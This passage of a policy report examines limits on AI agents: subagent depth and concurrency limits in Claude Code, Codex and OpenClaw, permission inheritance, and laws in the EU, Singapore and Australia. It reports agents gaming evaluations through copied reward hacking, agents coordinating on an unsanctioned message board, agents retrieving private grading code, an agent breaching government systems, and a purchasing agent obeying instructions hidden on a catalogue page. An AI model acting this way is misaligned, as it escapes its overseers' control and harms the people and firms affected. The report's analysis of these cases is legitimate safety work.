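| Total started | Subagents over a whole job or session | Long, heavy use of each subagent |
| Shared budget | Computing or money that the whole tree uses | Harmful actions that cost very little |

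Depth has the most dramatic effect. If every agent above the bottom layer starts b subagents, and there are d layers, the total number of subagents N is:

N = b + b² + … + b^d

For the walking guide, b is 5 and d is 3, so N is 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. Two more layers would add 625 and 3,125 subagents, for a total of 3,905.

| Spawn depth | Each agent starts 2 | Each agent starts 5 | Each agent starts 10 |
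| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 14 | 155 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 30 | 780 | 11,110 |
| 5 | 62 | 3,905 | 111,110 |

Few real jobs would fill the whole tree, but the table shows why limits are needed on both depth and children per agent. With only a depth limit of one, a lead agent could still start 3,905 subagents directly. With both limits in place, cutting the children per agent from five to two shrinks a five-layer tree more than removing two layers does.

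A limit on the number of subagents running at once restricts how much can go wrong in a given minute, but it allows more work per day as agents get faster. If 20 subagents may run at once and each takes ten minutes, an agent can use 2,880 in a day. If the next model takes one minute, the same limit allows 28,800. The limit can also block work in a deep tree of agents. If it counts agents that are waiting for reports, the walking guide's five regional agents and the first 15 district agents fill all 20 places before any agent has checked a route. Those agents would then have to check the routes themselves.

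A limit on the total number of subagents an agent can start doesn't loosen as agents get faster. A limit of 200 would cover the publisher's job but stop an agent that kept creating subagents by mistake. An agent could still give each subagent a hundred tasks. The count might also restart with each new session, so the limit has to apply to all of an owner's sessions combined, like the wholesaler's daily spending allowance.

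A shared budget comes closest to limiting the total amount of work. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's Codex that counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its example, all the subagents share 100,000 tokens, and Codex abandons the turn when the tokens run out. The count includes stored text that costs 90% less to reuse, so it measures the amount of work rather than its price. Split evenly among 155 subagents, 100,000 tokens would give each about 645, roughly a page of text, so the lead agent would have to use far fewer subagents.

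Claude Code has an optional spending limit in dollars, which now also covers subagents, according to Anthropic's July 2026 release notes. Once spending reaches the limit, the lead agent can't start more subagents, and those running in the background stop. Agents can do more work under the same dollar limit if computing gets cheaper, and under the same token limit if a better model does more with each token.

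Neither kind of budget measures harm, since a single command that uses little of either could delete all 125 routes from the live website. The publisher would still need limits on payments and other actions, and those would also have to cover the whole tree. For example, a limit of twenty outside emails would have to be shared among all the agents, because with twenty each, the total allowed would grow with every agent added.

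### What products allow by default

According to its November 2026 documentation, Claude Code limits how deeply subagents can be nested and how many can run at once, but Anthropic confirms that it does not limit how many an agent can start over a session. OpenAI's defaults for Codex were much tighter in May 2026, and by September the company had changed how it described them. OpenClaw, another agent program, instead sets limits for each parent agent separately.

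| Product | Depth | Children per agent | Running at once | Total per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 layers | No separate limit listed | 20 | No limit |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 layer | No separate limit listed | 6 | None listed |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | No separate limit listed | Codex chooses | None listed |
| OpenClaw | Adjustable | 5 active | Separate limit for each parent | None listed |

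The limits in Claude Code have gaps. Sessions in ultracode mode are exempt from the limit of 20. An agent can also resume a finished subagent without the software checking the limit, so more than 20 can work at once. Other features that run groups of agents follow their own rules. By July, one of these, dynamic workflows, had a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents, which Anthropic's 2026 changelog describes as advisory rather than enforced.

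In OpenClaw, each subagent that may start others has its own limit on active children, and those children don't count toward the lead agent's limit. A limit of five active children per agent would therefore allow 155 active subagents in three layers. A change to the depth limit applies to existing sessions, so an owner who lowers it doesn't have to wait for old agents to finish.

The September documentation for Codex lists settings for limiting how many subagents run at once and for turning them off, but none for depth. OpenAI doesn't say whether a fixed depth limit still applies. The rules on who can decide to delegate have also loosened. In May, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, it could also start them when a project's standing instructions called for it. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the highest setting, Ultra, lets the model delegate on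 its own when that would make the work much faster or better.

Even a requirement that the user ask before an agent starts subagents may be only an instruction to the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, reports that Codex by default instructs the model not to start subagents unless the user asks. A proactive mode replaces that instruction with permission to delegate. Another mode provides the tools without guidance, and Vaughan advises against it because the model then delegates inconsistently. The software could instead withhold the tool for starting subagents until the user asks. Claude Code does something similar by withholding the tool from most subagents at its depth limit.

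### How Claude Code's depth limit changed

Until June 2026, the main Claude Code session could start subagents, but those subagents couldn't start their own, as JessYT explains in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents*. Anthropic then changed the limits five times in just over eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code | Subagents if each agent starts five |
| --- | --- | --- |
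| Before 10 June | One layer | 5 |
| 10 June | Up to five layers | 3,905 |
| 17 July | No more than 200 started per session | 200 |
| 21 July | Back to one layer by default, with 20 running at once | 5 |
| 24 July | Three layers by default | 155 |
| 7 August | Limit of 200 per session removed | 155 |

The last column does not account for the limit on how many agents can run at once. It is also based on the default settings, but users can change both that limit and the depth limit.

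Anthropic set the original five-layer limit "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", according to its June 2026 release notes. Of the July limits, the limit of 200 was meant to stop loops in which agents keep delegating, and the limit of 20 was meant to stop one message from starting an unlimited number of agents. On 7 July, Anthropic had also made subagents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent, a handoff that adds a layer without dividing the work.

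According to Anthropic's August 2026 release notes, long sessions can keep starting new subagents now that the limit of 200 is gone. That is a good reason for a software company to remove the limit, since customers were presumably annoyed when a big job stopped halfway. A regulator who wanted to pace AI might have kept the limit because it stopped long sessions from starting more subagents.

OpenAI's reasons for Codex's one-layer limit in May were also mostly practical. More layers can turn a broad request into repeated rounds of delegation, which uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer. OpenAI added that limiting how many agents run at once doesn't remove the risk that deep trees of agents will raise costs and reduce predictability. Predictability helps safety somewhat, since an owner can supervise a small tree more easily. But neither company chose its limits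 to hold autonomy steady as models improve. The limits are product settings that the company or the user can raise.

### A subagent should not have more authority than its parent

Suppose the theatre's agent may spend $300 but can start a subagent that may spend $5,000. It can tell the subagent what to buy, so in practice its own limit is $5,000. To prevent this, everything a subagent may do must be something its parent may do:

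authority of subagent ⊆ authority of parent

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If the rule holds at every layer, no agent in the tree can exceed the authority a person gave the lead agent. A subagent can have less authority, such as permission to read the route descriptions but not change them.

When a limit is an amount, such as a spending limit, the parent agent has to share it with its subagents rather than copy it to each of them. If the lead agent and 155 subagents may each spend $300, together they can spend $46,800. What the parent keeps plus what it gives its subagents must never exceed the original $300. The right to start more agents also needs limiting. On Shajari's scale, only agents at A4, the top level, may give authority to others.

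Products follow this rule only in part. Codex subagents inherit the parent's sandbox restrictions, and Codex reapplies any changes the user has made during the session. In Claude Code, subagents normally inherit the parent's tools and permission mode, which determines what they must ask permission to do. They can't skip permission prompts altogether unless the main session does.

But a user can write a definition file that gives a Claude Code subagent tools its parent lacks. Anthropic suggests doing this to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation. The file can also let a subagent edit without asking, even when the main session asks before every edit. These exceptions aren't necessarily unsafe, because a person has chosen them. However, people usually ask Claude to write the file, so the protection depends on the person reading it. To find out what an agent can do, an auditor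 has to check both its own tools and the subagents it can start.

Inheritance can also give agents too much permission. If a Claude Code session accepts file edits automatically, its subagents do the same, even if their definition files ask for a stricter mode. The user can still take away a subagent's editing tools. If a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in that session, including the lead agent. The publisher might therefore let one route agent use the transport company's website and unintentionally give every other agent the same access.

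Agents must not be able to approve one another's requests on a person's behalf, or a blocked agent could get permission by asking another agent for it. In Claude Code, no agent's message counts as the user's approval or changes a subagent's permissions. Anthropic added this protection over several releases, according to its changelog. On 6 June, messages from a user's other sessions stopped carrying the user's authority. On 15 June, the company closed a gap that let a subagent request a blocked action without review. In July, it added a statement to background-task notices that no person had given any input, so that a session wouldn't act on approvals that a model had made up.

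The inheritance rule doesn't stop harmful combinations of permissions, such as the theatre agent's access to both customers' bookings and outside email. Splitting the permissions between two subagents doesn't help, because their parent can pass details reported by one to the other. If a rule restricts outside email once an agent has opened the customer list, that restriction therefore has to apply to every agent in the tree.

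### Bad behaviour can spread through a group

The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one misbehaves. Suppose each subagent has a 1% chance of cheating on its task, for example by reporting that a path is open without checking. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cheats is about 5% with five subagents and about 79% with 155. The publisher might accept one wrong report among 125, but the bigger danger is that other agents copy it.

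Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the plan was on record before the results came in, and used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents that had started cheating this way also cheated on new tasks.

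Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results are strong evidence that exposure to cheating can cause more of it, and they suggest that testing an agent alone can give a misleading picture of how it will behave in a group. They don't show how often cheating would start in an ordinary company, or how harmful it would be.

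None of the five limits addresses this directly, because what matters is which agents can see one another's work. In the walking guide's tree, each subagent reports only to its parent, so there are 155 links. If the lead agent and all 155 subagents could message one another freely, there would be 12,090:

number of links = n(n − 1)/2 = 156 × 155/2 = 12,090

An owner could limit the links between route agents by letting them report to their parent agent but not read one another's reports. A route agent that discovers a new timetable format then couldn't warn the others directly. The limit may also fail if the parent summarises a cheat and passes it on as a useful method. Since rejecting a cheat didn't protect the agents in Vaid's experiments, a parent should probably remove it from what it shares instead of including it as an example of what not to do.

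OpenAI's agents formed a group of this kind before the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. The main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

Small groups of agents also caused trouble. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that on 19 July five agents built on others' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

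A limit on spawn depth would not have stopped the 1,200 agents from forming a group, because they were supposed to be working separately. Blocking the links between them would have been more relevant. The incident isn't evidence of how often groups of agents behave like this, but it shows that results like Vaid's can occur outside the laboratory.

### What teams of agents can do

The ability to share work also makes teams of agents useful. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but turning such a long argument into steps a computer can check is an enormous job. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the checked version in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent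 teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

A strict limit on the number of agents running at once could have delayed this considerably. If 24 agents had worked throughout the 11 days and the work divided perfectly, six agents would have needed 44 days and a single agent 264. Real work divides less neatly, so the delay would probably have been smaller, but such a limit could still slow research even if each agent remained equally capable.

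Mathematics suits teams of agents because a proof checker tests every step the same way, whichever agent wrote it, so an agent can't get a false step accepted by persuading other agents. As long as people have stated the theorem correctly and the checker works, one researcher can trust far more output than she could read. The publisher has no such checker for reports of closed footpaths. Someone has to look for the notice or phone the council, because a false report can look just like a true one.

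Teams of agents can check some of their own work. In one Anthropic security tool, one group of agents looks for flaws in a program and others independently review every finding before it goes into the report. That should remove some mistakes, though agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. OpenAI recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploring code, testing and summarising. It advises more caution when several agents edit at once, because their changes can conflict.

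This suggests loosening limits on teams for some tasks before others. A hundred agents that read public web pages and return reports can waste money and mislead their owner, but she can discard the reports, whereas agents that edit the live guide can do damage before she sees anything. A cap could allow large teams for reading and for work that software can check reliably, and small ones for everything else. The cap would still give up much of the time that large teams save on jobs where agents have to act.

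### What counts as directing another agent?

Suppose a regulator writes this rule: "No agent may direct more than 20 other agents, or create more than one layer of subagents, without a person's approval." The numbers are clear, but it is difficult to say what counts as directing another agent.

Companies can easily avoid the rule if it covers only agents that another agent starts through a particular tool. Claude Code's limit of 20 subagents applies only to those started through its agent tool. Its users can also open background sessions, and Anthropic describes routines that start a session in the cloud on a schedule. An agent that can run ordinary commands might start another copy of Claude Code, or a different company's agent, without using the agent tool, and the effect on the owner's website would be the same.

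Messages are harder to limit because they can direct an agent that already exists. Since August 2026, a Claude Code session has been able to message the user's other sessions, either at the user's request or on its own. A message might contain a task, such as "rewrite the page for route 40", or only news, such as "the bridge on route 40 has closed", and the other agent might rewrite the page in either case. Agents can get around a rule that covers only orders by phrasing them as news, but a rule that covers all messages would also restrict harmless notices.

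A session in the Code tab of Claude's desktop app can send only a set number of messages to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. Anthropic raised that number from 10 to 20 on 9 November. The limit applies regardless of what the messages contain. A regulator could set a similar limit, which would be easy to audit, but it wouldn't cap how much work an agent delegates, because one long message can contain a hundred tasks.

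A better definition would look at whose authority the second agent uses. An agent would direct another if it starts it or gives it work, and the second agent then acts with the first owner's money, passwords or computing. That gives sensible answers in most cases:

| What the publisher's agent does | Does it direct another agent? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts an agent to check route 40 | Yes | The new agent works with the publisher's authority |
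| Schedules a new session for every night | Yes | Each session is a new agent with the same owner |
| Sends a task to a session the publisher opened herself | Yes | The other agent existed already but uses her authority |
| Hires another company's agent and gives it her website password | Yes | It can change her website |
| Asks the bus company's agent for a timetable | No | That agent uses the bus company's authority |
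| Asks another company's model one question | No | The model answers and takes no further steps |

This definition applies regardless of which model runs each agent, so a publisher who uses agents from three companies would still have one allowance. Someone would have to add up the three companies' counts, but none of the companies can see the others' records. The publisher could be responsible for keeping the total, with each company's bills as evidence.

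The bus company's agent is the most debatable case. To answer the publisher's request, it might start five subagents, and one of those might contact a mapping company's agent, which starts five more. Each company could stay within its own limit while a single request set off a long chain. Making the publisher responsible for the whole chain would be unfair, because she can't see or control what other companies' agents do. But ignoring the chain would let companies split a large tree of agents among contractors.

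The internet partly solves a similar problem by putting a number in each packet of data. Each router that passes the packet on lowers the number by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. A request between agents could carry the same kind of count. If the publisher's agent sent a request that allowed three more handovers, the agent that received the third would have to do the work itself or refuse. The linked tokens that South and colleagues propose for delegation could hold this number in a form that an agent can't alter.

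A handover count works only if every company's software enforces it. It limits how many times a request can be passed on, but not how many agents can receive it at each step, so each company would still need a limit on how many agents it starts. An agent could also get around the count by writing a new request in its own words, with a fresh count. To prevent that, the software would have to issue the counts and attach them to everything an agent sends while working on the original request.

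The July incident doesn't fit this definition well. OpenAI's agents had the same owner, but much of their cooperation happened through a shared message board, so a lawyer might struggle to say who directed whom. A rule for groups should therefore make the company that runs the agents responsible for every channel they can use to communicate, including those nobody meant them to use.

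## Laws and official rules on what agents may do alone

None of the main official rules on AI agents is meant to slow AI down. The binding ones protect people from particular decisions, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application, and don't cover most of what agents do. Much of the rest is advice, or law that has not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Test | Who must comply | Penalty |
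| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding since 2018 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | No decision by software alone, with three exceptions | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Listed high-risk uses | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Companies that supply the systems, with related duties for those that use them | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
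| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Advice | Any agent an organisation deploys | Each organisation chooses its own checkpoints | Nobody is obliged to | None |
| US federal agent standards | Advice, in preparation | Agents' security and identity | None yet | Nobody is obliged to | None |
| Australia's AI safety law | Bill planned for 2027 | Frontier AI companies | Not yet written | AI companies | "Significant penalties" |

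### The limit that already binds in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Suppose a hotel chain's agent reads 400 applications for cleaning jobs, rejects 380, books interviews with the other 20, and orders uniforms for the people the manager hires. A person has to take part in the 380 rejections, unless an exception applies. Article 22 doesn't cover the uniform order, regardless of how much the agent spends.

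A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person give their point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene, but the human steps in only after the decision and only if the person asks.

Article 22 is a true autonomy cap within its narrow scope, because it applies no matter how good the software is. Even if next year's model chose cleaners better than the manager does, the hotel chain still couldn't let it reject applicants alone.

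Courts have also looked at whether a human had a real part in the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found little sign that the review was more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A court might likewise treat 380 rejections as automated if a hotel manager clicked through them at five seconds each.

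These rulings partly address Green's complaint that putting a person nominally in charge makes a faulty system acceptable. But neither court set a minimum time per decision or a share of mistakes that a reviewer must catch. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it with a 2025 Act, which lets companies automate most such decisions if they offer safeguards, including human intervention on request.

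### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's best-known rule on human oversight, doesn't apply yet. It will cover high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also applies to suppliers outside Europe that sell there, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI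 Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate" with a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it generally doesn't require anyone to approve the system's actions. The hotel chain could therefore let its agent work all day while a trained employee monitors it on a screen with a stop button. Approval is required for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. However accurate the face-matching model is, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border agencies are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

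The duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The regulation also strengthens enforcement by the EU's AI Office, which may charge companies under its direct supervision up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to comply.

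The Act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, although suppliers and public authorities must bring systems meant for public authorities into line by August 2030. The hotel chain's supplier could release its hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 for as long as the design stays much the same. This exemption is awkward to apply to agents because suppliers replace the underlying model every few months. Most agents will soon lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant change, but otherwise an agent could become far more capable and still be exempt.

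Agents barely feature as a separate category. An annex to the July regulation lists codes for the kinds of AI that assessment bodies may check, and gives "Agentic AI" as an example of "other emerging AI technologies". The Act's rules depend on how an agent is used. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that pays invoices, releases software or runs AI experiments generally is not, even if it works unsupervised for a month.

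The Act's duties for companies that build general-purpose models are already in force, and the July changes did not alter them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. Companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, which include loss of human control under the EU's code of practice. This could lead a company to restrict its own agents. But the code lets each company define how much risk is acceptable, and the Act's numerical trigger for these duties is training compute, the measure Osogami criticises.

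### Advice from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers what agents do much more directly than either European law, regardless of who is affected. It advises organisations to assess the risks before deployment, limit each agent's tools and data, give agents traceable identities, and decide in advance when an agent must stop for human approval. Its suggested checkpoints include irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and anything that appears unusual for the agent.

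This would cover the uniforms. The hotel chain might require the manager's approval for any order above S$2,000, or only for those above S$200,000, because the framework lets each organisation set the amount. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain answerable under existing law for what their agents do. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends checking that human oversight still works over time, which is more than most binding rules require.

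US federal work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and cannot fine anyone, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, shared protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A related NIST project covers how organisations should identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Standards like these could one day help a bank enforce a limit on its agents, but they don't set that limit.

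President Biden's 2023 executive order, an earlier federal attempt at frontier AI rules, didn't use autonomy as a measure either. It centred on training compute, as Osogami notes, and President Trump later repealed it. The firmest American limits on automated action are rules for particular trades, such as the market access rule for stockbrokers and the state licensing law that Utah has relaxed for its prescription pilot.

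### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The journalist Mitchell (2026) reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had reached patients' details.

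The agent also reached three other government systems, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI knew by August but didn't notify the government until mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 10 November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted all of them. It also announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that breach their safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce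 the bill in 2027.

The commitments are softer than the headlines. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, and explore legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Ministers have gone further than that in their own statements, but without a bill nobody knows how much will survive. The Bot Mutiny article also lists six duties the government might impose:

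- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation
- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- respond as standards and rules change

None of these six restricts what an agent may do on its own, so a company could meet them all and still let an agent browse government websites unsupervised.

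The review's most unusual suggestion is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first for AI, although Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Under that offence, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

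Such an offence avoids the difficulty of proving intent, which serious crimes usually require. In a case like the Medicare one, possibly nobody at the company intended or even knew about the act. Prosecutors would instead examine what the company had done beforehand. Approval gates and access limits would be good evidence of reasonable steps, and a company that had removed them to save time would have to justify that decision. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June incident, and Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the planned laws would have covered it.

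### What the US and China agreed, and what they wrote down

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In its own account, China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details.

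According to the White House's summary of their November 2024 meeting, Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even a signed version of Bessent's sentence would leave open how involved a human must be. An officer who approves 200 targets in a morning is involved in the decisions, and so is one who spends an hour on each. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't settle that either. Bessent was also talking about military decisions, and nothing he described would restrict a company's agents.

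### Liability as an indirect limit

A government can limit agents' autonomy indirectly by making companies pay for the harm their agents cause. If a hotel chain has to compensate every guest whose booking its agent cancels by mistake, it has a reason to check cancellations before they go through.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, bought tickets on that basis, and the airline refused the discount. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and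 fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions, but it would be odd to hold a company responsible for its software's statements and not for its actions.

California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The principle is older in contract law, where a US federal act of 2000 recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

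The EU's new product liability directive extends liability to software makers by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier would have to rely on its contract.

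How much liability limits autonomy depends on the cost of checking. A company that counts only its own costs will have a person review an action if:

p × c × L > r

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is what the company must pay for each mistake, and r is the cost of the review. Suppose one in every 500 cancellations by the hotel chain's agent is wrong, a reviewer would catch half of these mistakes, and each review takes an employee two minutes, which costs about £0.80. If a mistake costs the chain £300, a review saves only £0.30 on average and isn't worth doing. If a court raises the cost of a mistake to £3,000, a review saves £3 on average, and the chain will add an approval gate even if no law requires one.

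When a better model arrives that makes one mistake in 5,000, the average saving falls back to £0.30 and the chain removes the gate. Unlike an autonomy cap, then, a limit that comes from liability disappears as agents improve. That is probably the right result for hotel bookings, but a regulator who wanted to hold autonomy steady couldn't rely on liability.

Liability also does little about the largest risks. A start-up with £1 million in the bank can't pay for £500 million of damage, so any damage beyond what it can pay has no effect on its decisions unless an insurer or a lender insists on limits. Liability also works only if someone can sue, and if agents speed up AI research faster than society can adjust, no individual can point to a loss to sue over.

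### Is any of this meant to slow AI?

The stated purposes of these rules suggest that they aren't meant to slow AI down. The European Union's July regulation describes the AI Act as a way to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Albanese presented Australia's planned protections as balancing opportunity with risk. In Britain, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI must spread throughout the economy, and that this won't happen unless people trust it. On that view, limits on agents are a way to increase their use.

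Some of these rules will slow particular uses of AI, whether or not lawmakers intended that. Hiring takes longer, for example, if a manager has to read 380 job applications. But the delay affects only decisions about individuals, which have little to do with how soon the next model is released.

The British committee comes close to addressing the work that matters for pacing. It lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including the lack of controls on how companies use models internally, enforceable containment, and a power to stop, but its report can't change the law. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), writing as minister for AI, acknowledges that frontier agents can increasingly act on their own. The government plans to respond with independent testing, stronger cyber defences and a specialist capability for major incidents involving agents. These measures would help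 the country withstand a rogue agent, but they wouldn't stop a company from giving its agents more to do.

Almost none of the rules described above cover an AI company's research agents, because these agents write code and run experiments rather than reject job applicants or cancel bookings. The European rules on individual decisions don't apply to that work, no matter how little of it a person checks. The waiting period that Amodei wants written into law would slow the work, but Congress has not enacted one.

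## Whether limits survive commercial pressure

The law leaves most limits on agents to the companies that build or use them, so a limit lasts only while those companies think it is worth the cost. They pay the full cost of reviewing agents' work, but if they stop, part of the harm falls on customers, suppliers and strangers, who have no say in the decision.

### What one firm would choose

Let a be the share of an agent's daily work that nobody reviews, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Reviewing everything would cost the firm £100 a day, so reviewing part of it costs 100(1 − a). The expected harm is 100a², which grows faster than a because unreviewed mistakes feed one another. Together:

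Total cost = 100(1 − a) + 100a²

If a is the share of the agent's work that goes unreviewed, the combined cost of review and harm is 100(1 − a) + 100a². This is lowest at a = 0.5, so a firm that pays for all the harm its agent does would review half the work. If it pays for only half the harm, its own cost is 100(1 − a) + 50a², which keeps falling until a = 1, so the firm would stop reviewing altogether.

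| Share of work nobody reviews | Cost of review | Expected harm | Total cost | Cost to a firm that bears half the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £100 | £0 | £100 | £100 |
| 0.25 | £75 | £6.25 | £81.25 | £78.13 |
| 0.5 | £50 | £25 | £75 | £62.50 |
| 0.75 | £25 | £56.25 | £81.25 | £53.13 |
| 1 | £0 | £100 | £100 | £50 |

Compared with reviewing half the work, giving up review saves this firm £12.50 a day and costs everyone else an extra £37.50.

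These numbers are only an illustration, and a slightly different formula gives a milder result. In the model that Darapaneni and colleagues use, each unreviewed action does some expected harm by itself, and more if mistakes spread:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly mistakes spread. In the middle example, h is 80% of c and β is 1.5, so the cheapest choice is to leave about 8% of actions unreviewed. If the firm bore only half the harm, it would leave 50% unreviewed. It would stop reviewing completely only if it escaped about 69% of the harm. If h were ten times c, the firm would review every action even if it bore only a fifth of the harm.

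Pushing harm onto outsiders weakens review in both models but ends it only in some cases. Nobody knows which cases are common because, according to the paper, nobody has measured in a real deployment either the harm per unreviewed action or how mistakes spread.

Their example of a purchasing agent shows how the harm is divided. The agent reorders supplies for a manufacturer, up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One supplier hides an instruction on its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and orders from that supplier forty times, at 20% above the market price, before anyone does the monthly review. The manufacturer pays the extra 20%, but the rival loses sales and may never find out why, even though it had no part in deciding how often to check the agent.

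The same split affects how much a firm should spend on controls. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a result from information security: under fairly broad assumptions, the best budget for preventing a loss is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. If an agent's expected harm is £1 million, the ceiling is about £370,000. For a firm that expects to pay for only half of that harm, the ceiling is about £185,000.

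As with liability, a better model loosens the limit. If an upgrade halves the harm to 50a², even a firm that pays for all the harm will choose a = 1.

### Rivals without a cap

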